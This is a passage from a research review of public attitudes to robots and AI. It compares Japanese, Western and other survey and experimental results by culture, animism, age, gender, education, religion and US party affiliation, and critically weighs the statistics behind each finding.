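| Kuri, a robot that looks little like a person | 6.77 | 6.97 |
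| The same woman, described as a robot | 4.61 | 5.68 |
| Nadine, a robot made to look like her | 3.34 | 5.19 |

Calling the woman a robot lowered Americans' comfort by 3.7 points and Japanese comfort by 1.7. Since the picture was the same, the drop must come from what people think about a machine that could pass for human. In the third experiment, Castelo and Sarvary described a robot as able or unable to understand and express emotions. The emotional abilities reduced Americans' comfort but not Japanese comfort. By contrast, Castelo and Sarvary mention an earlier experiment in which Americans were more comfortable than the Japanese with robots described as curious and friendly.

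Japanese people may be no more accepting than others of robots that are plainly machines. *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (Zeng, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) asked 176 Germans and 169 Japanese whether they would accept autonomous cleaning robots in their city. Germans averaged 5.74 out of 7 and the Japanese 5.44. This difference was barely significant, and the study made 21 such comparisons, so it may be due to chance. The differences in fear and perceived threat were clearer. For example, the Japanese rated the robot as more of an emotional threat than the Germans did (3.19 compared with 2.38). The two groups did not differ significantly in how humanlike they wanted robots to be.

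Zeng and colleagues also used an algorithm to estimate which attitudes influence acceptance, based on how people's answers were related. Social norms had a direct effect in both countries. Usefulness and interest had direct effects only among Germans, while trust and fear had direct effects only among the Japanese. The method relies on strong assumptions, including the researchers' assumption that acceptance does not influence the other attitudes, but the results suggest that people can be similarly accepting for different reasons.

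Moral judgments of robots can also be similar across countries. In earlier American studies, people blamed a robot more than a human for failing to sacrifice one life to save several. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, found similar judgments in Japan and the United States. However, Castelo and Sarvary cite experiments in which the Japanese were more willing than Americans to let robots intervene in moral dilemmas. This willingness is closer to delegation than comfort with robots is, and it would fit a weaker wish for human control in Japan.

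Ge and colleagues cite research in which Koreans and Japanese took a less human-centred view of a robot's "mind" than Germans and Americans did. They also warn against calling every such result anthropomorphism, which means seeing human traits in other things. Someone may regard a machine as active or alive without likening it to a person, and a questionnaire limited to human traits would not measure this.

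### Shinto, Buddhism and animism

A popular explanation for these differences is animism, the belief that objects and natural things can have a spirit or life. MIT Media Lab's *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not* quotes Osamu Tezuka, the cartoonist who created the robot hero Astro Boy, as saying that the Japanese do not separate man from the world around him, and that "we accept robots easily along with the wide world about us".

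Scholars have made similar arguments. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) summarises a paper by Naho Kitano, who links Japanese confidence in robots to the idea that natural and technological things have a soul. In *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), Danit Gal traces the view of robots as partners to Shinto and to the Buddhist belief that inanimate objects also have the character of the Buddha. The same summary also gives more ordinary reasons, such as friendly robots in cartoons and the hope that machines will care for an ageing population.

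Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023) give the fullest psychological explanation of these differences in *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots*. They suggest that early societies in both East and West may have been animist. Eastern traditions continued to emphasise that humans live alongside other spirits or forces, while Western religion and philosophy came to treat humans as unique. People who see humans as unique should regard machines as outsiders, and psychologists have long known that people favour their own group. Capable machines also threaten their jobs and their belief that humans are superior. People who don't see humans as unique should feel less threatened.

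One objection is that few people today strictly hold these beliefs. Yam and colleagues reply that old ways of life can shape habits long after they have ended, and that more than 80% of Japanese people still take part in some Shinto practices. They also offer a rival explanation, that people in Asia have had more exposure to robots, and acknowledge that studies comparing East and West have produced conflicting results.

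The largest direct test supports the hypothesis. Ikari, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots*, asked 1,979 Japanese and 1,802 Americans to judge 13 scenes in which someone mistreats a robot, for example by shooting at it with a pellet gun. The Japanese found the mistreatment less acceptable than the Americans did, by about half a standard deviation. Within Japan, people with more animist habits, such as feeling that a handmade object acquires part of its maker's soul, showed more moral concern for robots. In the United States, people who saw humans as the centre of the world showed less concern.

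Ikari and colleagues provide the individual-level evidence that the study by Ge and colleagues lacks, but their evidence is about whether people think it wrong to hurt a robot. A person can think that, as she does about hurting a dog, without wanting the robot to make decisions. Ikari and colleagues also combined their questions about animism with questions about anthropomorphism, because the answers were so closely correlated, so their result doesn't show whether a belief in spirits matters or only a tendency to treat things like people.

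In Castelo and Sarvary's experiments, Japanese participants saw robots as slightly more lifelike than Americans did (2.56 compared with 2.23 on a five-point scale). Each extra point was associated with 0.69 points more comfort, so this difference accounts for about 0.2 points of comfort. The two countries differed in comfort by a further 0.77 points. On these figures, seeing robots as lifelike may explain some of the difference in comfort, but only a small part.

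A comparison of Japan and Sweden found, at most, weak links between animist beliefs and attitudes to AI. In the survey, 1,818 people in Japan and 137 in Sweden said which things they considered alive, from trees and mountains to cars and mobile phones. In Japan, 44% attributed life to natural phenomena or artificial objects, compared with 26% in Sweden. Animist beliefs in Japan correlated with slightly more negative attitudes to concrete uses of AI and slightly less negative attitudes to emotional relationships with it. Both correlations were about 0.1 in size, and neither appeared in Sweden.

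In Japan, animists and other people differed by 0.19 standard deviations. If the same is true in Sweden, an 18-percentage-point difference in how common animism is would separate the two countries by about 0.03 standard deviations, which is too small to notice. The Swedish sample was too small to rule out a modest effect, and many of the Japanese participants were students or had an interest in AI, so the evidence isn't decisive. Still, the attitudes that mattered most were the same in both countries. People who wanted AI to be a friend or partner rather than a tool were less negative about it, and people who feared for their jobs tended to be more negative.

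Shinto, a Japanese religion, also doesn't easily explain why Chinese participants in the chatbot study scored higher than Japanese participants on both animism and seeing technology as human. Buddhism could explain a similarity between the two countries, but not why China scored higher. The same psychologists surveyed students in Canada and found no significant difference in animism between those of East Asian and European descent, even though the East Asian students were warmer towards chatbots.

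### Treating nations as cultures

Critics of the animism hypothesis object to its picture of Japan as well as to the statistics. *Global AI Ethics* (2019) reports that many ethnographers consider the picture of happy coexistence with robots incomplete. Most Japanese families have been rather unwilling to use robots to care for elderly relatives and prefer human carers. Makoto Kureha (呉羽) criticises what he calls the "techno-animism theory", in which the Japanese have a unique affinity with artificial objects. He notes that some people present this attitude as Japan's advantage in building a society where humans and machines live together. The theory could have become popular without much evidence because it flatters Japan and suits its robot industry.

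Comparing countries also hides differences between cultures within them, as when a survey reports one figure for the United States. In the study by Ge and colleagues, the gap on connection between African Americans and European Americans was more than 40% of the gap between European Americans and Chinese participants. Ge and colleagues also point to Cree, Lakota and Hawaiian communities, which traditionally see all living beings and things as interconnected. Some scholars have drawn on such traditions to propose that people "make kin" with AI.

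East Asian countries also differ from one another. Chinese and Japanese participants responded differently to chatbots, and the Melbourne study found far more trust in AI in China than in Japan. Any explanation that applies to East Asia as a whole also has to account for these differences.

Comparing regions within a country isolates culture better than comparing countries, because people in the same country share a government, an economy and much of their news. Yam and colleagues cite research finding that people are more interdependent in regions of China that traditionally grew rice and more independent in regions that grew wheat. Asking people in both kinds of region how much control and autonomy they want for AI would test the models of the self more fairly than comparing China with the United States.

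In a survey of students in Canada, those of East Asian descent expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot slightly more if they were born outside Canada (average 2.83) than if they were born there (2.56). Growing up in Canada may have made those born there a little less enthusiastic about chatbots, but the comparison is rough, since families who emigrated a generation earlier may also differ from recent arrivals in other ways.

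## Age, gender and education

In most countries, older people worry more about AI than younger people do. In many countries, women also worry more than men, and people with little schooling more than people with a lot. Some of these gaps are as wide as the gaps between countries. Almost all of this evidence is about optimism, and the little evidence about control comes mainly from questions about work.

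### Age

Poushter and colleagues compared adults under 35 with those aged 50 and over in Pew's 2025 survey. They write that the older group was more likely to be mainly concerned about AI in 18 of the 25 countries, although their chart shows a significant gap in 19. The table gives the share who were mainly concerned in ten of these countries.

| Country | Under 35 | 35 to 49 | 50 and over | Gap between youngest and oldest |
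|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 18% | 45% | 59% | 41 points |
| Brazil | 32% | 52% | 60% | 28 points |
| Italy | 34% | 41% | 58% | 24 points |
| Japan | 14% | 16% | 38% | 24 points |
| Australia | 42% | 43% | 57% | 15 points |
| Britain | 31% | 35% | 46% | 15 points |
| Germany | 20% | 23% | 35% | 15 points |
| Israel | 14% | 20% | 29% | 15 points |
| Sweden | 24% | 26% | 36% | 12 points |
| United States | 47% | 48% | 54% | 7 points |

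The median gap across all 25 countries is 15 points. In Japan, Germany and Australia, people aged 35 to 49 answered almost exactly as the youngest group did, so the divide comes at around age 50. In Greece and Brazil, this age group's answers were closer to those of the oldest group. In ten of the 19 countries, older people were also less likely to answer the question, so the gaps are a little wider among people who gave an opinion.

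Excitement varies with age too. In Pew's survey, 46% of adults under 35 in Israel were mainly excited about AI, compared with 15% of those aged 50 and over. Younger adults therefore contributed a lot to Israel's first place for excitement in the survey.

Pew found no significant age gap in concern in India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Turkey or South Korea. In all of these countries except South Korea, many adults had never heard of AI and may have had no settled view. South Korea is harder to explain, because 52% of adults under 35 had heard a lot about AI, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over, yet the two groups were about equally concerned. Younger people's greater knowledge of AI may help explain the age gap in concern elsewhere, but in South Korea a large difference in knowledge came without one.

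In the 2026 Ipsos AI Monitor, under-35s were the most excited age group (56%) and also the most nervous (52%), though their nervousness was only two points above the average for all ages (50%). This is consistent with Pew's results, because Pew would put someone who feels both equally in its middle category.

The Monitor's online panels may also understate the age gap. A 70-year-old who signs up for online surveys is probably more comfortable with technology than most people her age. If younger panel members are more likely to agree with any statement, as the American test of opt-in panels suggests, this would inflate both the excitement and the nervousness they report.

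### Young Americans since 2021

Pew has asked Americans the same question every year since 2021. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the share of each age group who were mainly concerned.

| Year | 18 to 29 | 30 to 49 | 50 to 64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
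| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Concern rose at all ages between 2022 and 2023. It then levelled off among people over 65 and fell among those aged 50 to 64, but kept rising among the youngest adults. The gap in concern between the oldest and youngest groups shrank from 20 points in 2024 to 4 in 2026. Over the five years, the share of under-30s who were mainly excited fell from 25% to 11%.

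Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) reports a similar change among more than 1,500 Americans aged 14 to 29. The share who said AI made them excited fell by 14 points in a year, to 22%, while the share who said it made them angry rose by 9 points, to 31%. Anxiety stayed at about 42%. About half still used AI at least weekly, much as in 2025, but excitement fell even among daily users, by 18 points to 44%.

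Fear for jobs may explain some of young people's concern about AI, but the age groups most likely to expect job losses are not always the most concerned. McClain and Park found that 73% of under-30s expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. Among people aged 50 to 64, the least concerned group in 2026, 72% expected the same. People over 65 were the least likely to expect job losses (63%), yet no group was more concerned about AI. The same forecast may frighten someone looking for her first job more than someone close to retirement. Under-30s are also the most likely to think AI will be bad for society and for them personally, and most of them expect it to make creativity and human connection harder.

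Even before this latest rise, under-35s in the United States were more likely to be mainly concerned about AI than those in any other country in Pew's 2025 survey. Australia came closest at 42%, and Canada was at 36%.

There is less evidence that young people elsewhere have turned against AI. The Next Web (2026) cites a European Commission survey in which younger workers were among the most afraid of losing their jobs to AI, along with workers with lower incomes or less education. A single survey doesn't show whether that fear has grown, and people can fear for their jobs and still be more excited than worried about AI overall.

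allAfrica's *What Will AI Do for Us?* (2026) describes young people in ten countries in Africa and South Asia as generally more optimistic than young Westerners about what AI can do for their work prospects and social lives. The survey covered no Western countries, so the comparison depends on other studies with other questions. Even so, "young people are souring on AI" is a safe description of the United States and not yet of the world.

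### Gender

In some of the countries Pew surveyed, women were more likely than men to be mainly concerned about AI. Poushter and colleagues don't give an exact number of countries, writing "many" in their summary and "some" in the chapter on concern. Their one example is Britain, where 47% of women and 32% of men were mainly concerned. In about half of the countries, men were more likely than women to have heard a lot about AI. The difference was especially large in Hungary, where 49% of men and 27% of women had heard a lot.

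*Factors Associated with AI Use in a Norwegian Sample* cites a synthesis of 18 studies in which men used generative AI more than women across nearly all regions and sectors. The size of this gap varies a great deal. Among the young Americans in Gallup's survey, 54% of males and 50% of females used AI at least weekly. But Stephany and Duszynski (2026), in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, found that 36% of British men aged 18 to 24 and 22% of British women of that age used generative AI weekly for personal purposes. The British data are from 2023 and 2024, when fewer people used these tools.

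### Why women are more sceptical

In a study published in *PNAS Nexus* in January 2026, Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues tested whether women are more sceptical of AI than men because they tolerate less risk and because AI threatens their jobs more. They surveyed 3,049 Americans and Canadians from YouGov's opt-in panel, according to *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026).

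Participants rated whether the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits on a scale from 0 to 10, with higher numbers meaning greater risk. According to NDTV's *Why women are more wary of artificial intelligence than men*, women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38 in November 2023. Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026) says women are about 11% more likely to think the risks outweigh the benefits, but 11% is the relative difference between these two averages. Both averages are slightly below the middle of the scale, so neither sex was strongly negative.

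The researchers measured risk tolerance by offering people a choice between a certain $1,000 and an even chance of $2,000 or nothing. Both options are worth $1,000 on average, so anyone who takes the certain money is avoiding risk. The researchers estimated people's exposure to job loss from their education and occupation. They concluded that women's greater risk aversion and greater exposure to job loss both contribute to their scepticism.

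An experiment in the same survey gives stronger evidence about risk. Participants read about a company adopting generative AI, and the researchers varied the probability that this would be good for its workforce overall. When a gain in jobs was certain, men and women supported adoption about equally. As the probability fell, women's support dropped more sharply than men's.

Magistro interprets women's stronger reaction to a lower chance of a good result as an aversion to uncertainty. But a lower chance also makes adoption worse on average, so women might instead have reacted more strongly because they care more about the workers who would lose out. A scenario with guaranteed job losses would help separate the two explanations. If women are reacting to uncertainty, they should agree with men again when the loss is certain.

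The evidence on exposure to job loss is less clear. Munis (2026), in *Women are avoiding the very technology that threatens them most*, reports that AI is three times as likely to automate a job held by a woman than one held by a man. But *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, a study of 1,151 people, found that men were slightly more anxious than women about AI replacing them at work, with averages of 2.95 and 2.83. Fear for one's own job therefore seems a doubtful explanation, though women could still worry about AI's effect on employment in general.

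Another possibility is that women are less familiar with AI. *Gender differences in artificial intelligence* reports that women used AI less than men, felt they knew less about it, were more anxious about it and had less positive attitudes towards it. The study connects this to stereotypes that discourage women from technical subjects. But less positive attitudes could also lead women to use AI less and so become less familiar with it. In Borwein and Magistro's survey, women were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than men to say they didn't know what AI's benefits are, which suggests that some of the gap reflects uncertainty rather than opposition.

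Stephany and Duszynski argue that unfamiliarity only partly explains why fewer women use generative AI, and that women also give more weight to AI's harm to society. In the British government survey of 9,172 people that they used, 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI at least weekly for personal purposes. The gender gap was 16.8 points among people worried about AI's effect on mental health, and 45.7 points among those who also knew a lot about AI. If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle for women, we would expect the gap to be small among well-informed people.

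Chance may account for much of the 45.7-point gap, though, because the researchers reported gaps for groups as small as 50 people. With 25 men and 25 women, the margin of error could be as much as 28 points either way. The gap was also only 6 points among people who were worried about jobs as well as mental health, which fits the argument poorly.

The researchers also matched people from 2023 with similar people from 2024, then compared matches in which the 2024 person knew more about AI or was more optimistic about its effect on society. The table shows weekly use among 18- to 35-year-olds.

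| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Later person knew more about AI | 18% to 31% | 19% to 46% |
| Later person was more optimistic about society | 14% to 34% | 22% to 38% |

Greater knowledge was associated with a larger increase in AI use among men, and greater optimism with a slightly larger increase among women. The increase with optimism was 20 points for women and 16 for men, and Stephany and Duszynski found it statistically significant only for women. But the two figures are nearly the same, and the difference in significance doesn't show that women and men really differ. The data for the two dates also come from different people, as the researchers acknowledge, so the comparison can't show that optimism leads anyone to use AI.

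Women may also distrust AI because some of its harms fall mainly on them. Euronews (2026) gives the example of sexually explicit deepfakes, which are fake images or videos of real people. This explanation is plausible, but neither of the two larger studies tests it. Borwein and her colleagues varied only the effect on a company's workers, and the British index of perceived risks covers mental health, the environment, data privacy and jobs. Researchers could test it by mentioning deepfakes to a random half of participants before asking everyone what they think of AI.

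### Education

In about half of the 25 countries Pew surveyed, people with less education were more concerned about AI. Poushter and colleagues don't say how large the differences are, and in several of these countries people with less education were less likely to answer.

Pew also defined "less education" differently across countries. It counted people whose schooling ended with upper secondary school as more educated in middle-income countries but less educated in high-income ones. This makes sense for comparing people with their compatriots, because a university degree is much rarer in Kenya than in Canada. But it means that the education gaps in Kenya and Canada are between groups divided at different levels of schooling.

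Age may fully explain a gap between education groups, because older people are more concerned about AI and have often had less schooling than younger people. Suppose that half of young Greeks and a quarter of older Greeks have studied beyond secondary school, that the two age groups are equally large, and that studying has no effect on concern at any age. Pew's figures for Greece then imply that 32% of the more educated and 43% of the less educated would be mainly concerned, an 11-point gap due only to age.

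Internet use is similarly hard to separate from education. In Greece, people who were online almost constantly were far less concerned than everyone else, but they are presumably also younger and better educated. In the 2021 World Risk Poll, people with internet access were more optimistic than people without it at every level of education, so education alone doesn't explain the difference. Income could be the reason, since it often determines who can afford a connection.

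Knowledge of AI is also distinct from education, since people can learn about AI at work without a degree and graduates can ignore the subject. In Poland, 68% of people who were constantly online had heard a lot about AI, compared with 26% of those who were not. Pew compares people by one trait at a time, so its comparisons cannot separate education from income, internet use and knowledge of AI. That would require comparing people who differ in one of these traits but are alike in the others.

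### Group gaps and country gaps

Pew's 2025 survey measured the share of people in 25 countries who were mainly concerned about AI. The average difference between two countries is about 11 points. The gap between young and old is larger than that in most of the countries, and so is the 15-point gap between men and women in Britain. In Greece, the age gap is larger than the gap between South Korea and the United States, the two countries furthest apart.

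The age gap makes age look more important than it is, because it compares only adults under 35 with those 50 and over. A fairer measure is how much of the total variation in concern each trait accounts for. Differences between countries account for about 4% of the variation if each country counts equally. If a quarter of adults are under 35, a quarter are 35 to 49 and half are older, age accounts for about 11% of the variation in Greece, 2% in Britain and less than 0.5% in the United States. Country is therefore usually a slightly better guide than age to whether someone is mainly concerned, but both are poor guides.

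The United States ranked first for concern because its younger adults were so worried. Americans aged 50 and over were less concerned than people of that age in Brazil, Greece, Italy and Australia. Among Americans under 35, 47% were concerned, compared with 38% of Japanese people aged 50 and over.

Age structure explains little of how countries rank overall. If over-50s were 15 percentage points more likely than younger adults to be concerned, a country where they make up 60% of adults would have a level of concern only about 3 points higher than one where they make up 40%.

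In the Ipsos Monitor, country matters far more than age. China and Canada were 57 points apart on excitement, while the most excited age group was only about 6 points above the overall average. The Monitor's use of online panels probably explains part of the contrast with Pew.

### Human control and AI autonomy

Questions about AI at work address control more directly than questions about concern and excitement. *Beyond Positive Response Rates* reports that acceptance of different workplace uses in Europe ranged from 16% to 67%, depending mainly on whether people thought AI was helping workers or replacing human judgement. Younger people were more accepting of every use, especially in recruitment, safety and task allocation. Older people were more cautious, particularly about monitoring and automated decisions. Men were slightly more positive than women. The age differences suggest that younger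 Europeans are more willing to delegate some decisions to AI, but they do not show that younger people care less about human control.

Young people's acceptance of AI has limits, at least in the United States. When Gallup asked employed Americans under 30 which work they would trust most, 69% chose work done without AI, 28% chose work a person had done with AI's help, and almost nobody chose work done by AI alone. Gallup did not ask older workers this question, so the results can't show whether younger workers are more or less trusting than older ones.

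In *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, women averaged 3.10 and men 2.95 on a measure of fear that machines will revolt. The difference is about an eighth of a standard deviation and only just significant (p = 0.04), and it was one of nine comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance. The measure is related to losing control, but fear of a revolt is not the same as a preference about control.

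Age and education are also related to which authorities people trust to regulate AI, though this trust is weak evidence about control. In 19 countries, younger adults trusted China more than older adults did. People with more education trusted the European Union more than people with less education did, also in 19 countries.

It would be risky to infer the missing preferences from differences in optimism between groups, because Biały and colleagues conclude from their review that the effects of traits such as age, gender and education depend on the social context and the type of AI. It would be better to describe the same system to each group with and without a human who approves each decision, and compare how far support drops without the human.

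## Religion and political ideology

In many countries, religious people are slightly less likely than others to think AI is good for society. In the United States, however, they ask chatbots for moral advice more often than other people do. Republicans are now somewhat more optimistic about AI than Democrats and more likely to trust their country to regulate it, but large majorities of both parties want the most powerful systems to have an off switch.

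### Why religion could have either effect

Believers may object to machines taking over roles they reserve for humans or for God. *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence* (Rice and Wu, 2025) summarises an argument that conservative Christians may see AI as a threat to the soul and God's central place, while liberal Christians may worry more about injustice. Both may welcome AI that improves health. On this argument, Hindus and Buddhists may be less concerned because of their beliefs about reincarnation and consciousness.

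*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of resistance from religious institutions. The Vatican has warned against putting artefacts in God's place, and a Catholic website stopped calling its AI a "priest" within two days of launching it, after a public backlash. The researchers nevertheless predicted that religious people would be more open to moral advice from AI. Believers are used to seeking guidance from clergy, scripture and one another, and many value deference to authority. Someone who thinks moral truths are objective may care less whether a priest or a program states them. Chatbots also have some godlike qualities, since they seem to know almost everything, are always available and have no body.

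Both predictions could be right, since using AI is different from approving of it. Studies also differ in whether they measure religious affiliation (the religion a person identifies with), practice (such as attending services or praying), or belief (what a person holds to be true). A lapsed Catholic may identify as Catholic without practicing or believing, and someone who prays daily may never go to church.

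### Religious commitment in 20 economies

Rice and Wu analysed a Pew telephone survey of 32,330 adults in 20 economies, conducted between December 2019 and March 2020. Pew asked whether the development of AI had mostly been good or bad for society, and 65% of those who chose a side said good. The measure of religiousness averages how often people attend services and how important religion is to them, so it can't separate attendance from personal commitment, and it doesn't include religious affiliation.

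More religious people were less positive about AI. Each one-unit increase in religiousness, slightly more than one standard deviation, multiplied the odds of calling AI good rather than bad by 0.84, which would lower a 65% share saying "good" to about 61%. The difference between the lowest and highest possible religiousness scores is about 12 percentage points. For comparison, men were about 8 points more positive than women in the same analysis.

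These figures control for sex, age, education, trust in institutions and views of science. If religion makes some people doubt science, and those doubts make them warier of AI, the figures leave out that part of religion's effect. The total difference between religious and secular people could therefore be larger.

Rice and Wu analysed each economy separately and found that more religious people were significantly less positive in 11 of the 20. The association was strongest in Malaysia, with an odds ratio of 0.65, followed by Poland (0.71) and Germany (0.72). These countries have different religious traditions, so the doctrine of any one religion can't fully explain the association. Religiousness made almost no difference in India, Singapore, Britain or Spain. In Japan, more religious people were more positive (1.19), but the result wasn't significant.

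Religious countries weren't necessarily more negative about AI. India, where religion is important to most people, was the most positive of the 20 countries, and largely secular France and the Czech Republic were the least positive. Inferring from these countries that faith makes people like AI would be an ecological fallacy. In analyses of the World Values Survey, religious and secular values are one of several possible explanations for national differences.

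The survey also does not show that religion makes people wary of AI, because AI may itself weaken religion. In an experiment in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, 1,400 people read about advances either in AI or in other sciences, and reading about AI reduced religious conviction more. If learning about AI makes people both less religious and more positive about it, religious people will look warier even if their faith has no effect on their views of AI.

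Surveys differ on whether more religious people view AI more or less favorably. *How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence among students* reports that more religious students in Poland and Britain were more willing to express trust in AI. In the Pew data, Poland had one of the strongest negative associations between religiosity and thinking AI good for society. Both results could be correct, because students aren't typical of the population and trust is a different measure. Rice and Wu cite a 2018 American survey in which members of non-Christian religions supported developing AI more than Christians did. That survey and Pew's both predate ChatGPT, so neither shows how religious people feel about the chatbots they can now use.

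### Asking a chatbot for moral advice

In two studies in 2025, Zheng and colleagues asked 695 Americans how often they sought moral advice from an AI chatbot, from "never" to "once a day or more". People who attended services and prayed more often sought this advice more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33 in the two studies. Self-rated religiousness was more weakly correlated with seeking advice (0.21 and 0.27). Both associations remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, income, social status and politics.

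Religious practice may predict seeking advice from chatbots better than describing oneself as religious does, because regular worship makes people used to asking for guidance. But the questions about prayer, attendance and chatbots all used the same frequency scale, while the question about being religious didn't. Participants who tend to choose high frequencies would therefore strengthen the correlation between practice and advice-seeking more than the correlation between self-description and advice-seeking.

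Religious Americans seem to ask chatbots for moral advice largely because they seek moral advice more often in general. The researchers measured how often people sought such advice from 13 sources that were neither AI nor religious. This general habit accounted for about 72% of the association between religious practice and asking chatbots in the first study and 45% in the second. Seeing chatbots as trusted authorities on moral questions accounted for a little over 20% in each.

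The second study also tested deference to authority. More observant participants valued deference much more highly, but deference explained nothing further once the statistical model included the other attitudes. Deference could still be part of the explanation. If deferential people ask a chatbot because they regard it as an authority, then the chatbot's perceived authority, which the model already included, would capture the effect of deference.

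Asking a chatbot for advice is also very different from delegating to it, because the person can ignore the answer. Zheng and colleagues don't claim that their participants followed what chatbots told them.

### Experiments on thinking about God

*Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) reports eight experiments with 2,462 participants. When participants had God in mind, they were more willing to consider recommendations from AI and relied less on human ones. The recommendations ranged from food and entertainment to investment funds and dental procedures.

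According to Fuqua School of Business' *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, Cutright started from the idea that religion and technology both often seem to diminish the role of humans. The researchers concluded that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans make mistakes, so they rely less on human advisers. Unlike deference, this explanation requires no special respect for the machine. The researchers also found supporting evidence in data from 53,563 people in 21 countries on the use of automated investment advisers, though such data can't show that religion causes people to use these advisers.

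In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) repeated the five online experiments, following the original procedures closely, but couldn't reproduce the main effect. FORRT's replication database records the attempt as failed in its entry *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, which lists correlations between 0.00 and 0.03 for four of the experiments. A correlation of 0.03 means that thinking about God accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in people's answers.

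Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments and could not explain why the effect did not replicate. In *Reply to Moore et al*, Karataş and Cutright (2024) respond that the effect depends on whether participants follow the instructions and on what they already think of AI. This is possible, but it needs to be tested in a new experiment. Until then, there is little reason to believe that briefly thinking about God makes people more receptive to AI.

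Part of the proposed mechanism may still be right. In *How Thinking About God Transforms Self Recognition and AI Preferences*, Japanese participants who wrote about God felt smaller than those who wrote about daily activities. But feeling small is only the first step in the mechanism, and it could also lead someone to rely more on a priest or a doctor. The failed replication doesn't contradict Zheng and colleagues' findings, because years of religious practice could shape habits even if a short writing task doesn't.

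### What American Christians say about AI

Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,200 American Protestants online, all of whom attend services at least monthly. According to Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 churchgoers concerned about AI's impact on Christianity*, 61% were concerned about AI's influence on their religion, including 67% of those with evangelical beliefs and 55% of the rest. Since everyone surveyed was a regular churchgoer, attendance alone is unlikely to explain this gap, which suggests that what people believe matters too. Churchgoers were evenly divided on whether pastors should use AI to prepare sermons, with 44% in favour and 43% against.

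The Christian polling firm Barna and Gloo, a technology company that serves churches, surveyed 1,514 American adults in November 2025. Christianity Daily's *American Christians say AI spiritual advice is as trustworthy* reports that 34% of practising Christians agreed that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as a pastor's, compared with 30% of all adults. The difference is small, and the statement is hard to interpret because an atheist who thinks pastors' advice is worthless could agree with it without trusting AI. Age mattered more than religion, with about 40% of both millennials and Generation Z agreeing.

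Christianity Daily's *Half of practicing Christians trust AI for spiritual growth* reports that 48% of practising Christians trusted AI to help them grow spiritually. But most also worried about AI replacing God, according to Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God*. They may accept AI as an aid to their faith without accepting it as a religious authority.

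### Democrats and Republicans

Research from before ChatGPT found that American conservatives were warier of AI than liberals were. Rice and Wu describe a representative survey from early 2020 in which liberals supported AI more and trusted scientists more, but trusted technology companies less.

By 2026 Republicans were the more optimistic party about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on two surveys of about 1,300 adults each, from a panel recruited by probability sampling. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) covers 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels. The table combines these results with Pew's from March 2025.

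| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI's impact on the US to be positive (Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026) | 15% | 22% |
| Expect it to be negative (Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026) | 41% | 36% |
| More excited than concerned (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | 14% | 23% |
| More concerned than excited (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | 61% | 52% |
| Trust the US to regulate AI effectively (Poushter and colleagues, March 2025) | 36% | 54% |
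| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026) | 80% | 58% |
| The most powerful AI should have a guaranteed off switch (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | 88% | 83% |
| Companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show control (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | 84% | 83% |

The parties differ little in optimism, and pessimists outnumber optimists in both. In the Annenberg survey, the 5-point gap in negative expectations is within the margin of error, though the gap in positive expectations is slightly outside it. The centre's earlier survey, from February and March 2026, found similar results, but this is weak confirmation because most of the respondents were the same people.

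The change since 2020 is also hard to measure exactly, because the older survey compared liberals with conservatives and the newer ones compare supporters of different parties. Still, it is no longer safe to assume that the American right is more averse to AI than the left.

The Annenberg results suggest some reasons for Democrats' greater pessimism. Among Democrats, 58% expected AI to harm environmental protection, compared with 37% of Republicans, and 66% expected it to harm employment, compared with 50%. Democrats were also more likely to worry about losing their own job or hours to AI (35% versus 21%). But 57% of each party expected AI to benefit medical research. Partisan disagreements about AI may partly reflect older disagreements about the environment and the economy.

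### Trust in government and the wish for control

The partisan gap in trust is much wider than the gap in optimism, and probably has more to do with who is in power. Pew asked its question two months after a Republican president took office. In most of the countries Pew surveyed, Poushter and colleagues found that supporters of the governing party were more likely than others to trust their country to regulate AI. If this explains the American gap, the gap should shrink or reverse under a Democratic president.

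The question about whether the government has done too little has the same problem, because someone who says "too little" may want stricter rules or may just disapprove of the government. Party loyalty can't explain all of Republicans' answers, though, since 58% of them said their own party's government had done too little, up from 53% a few months earlier.

The AI Policy Institute asked more directly about human control, and the parties nearly agreed. The 5-point gap on the off switch could be due to chance. Democrats are therefore more worried about AI than Republicans, but not clearly more likely to want humans to be able to stop it.

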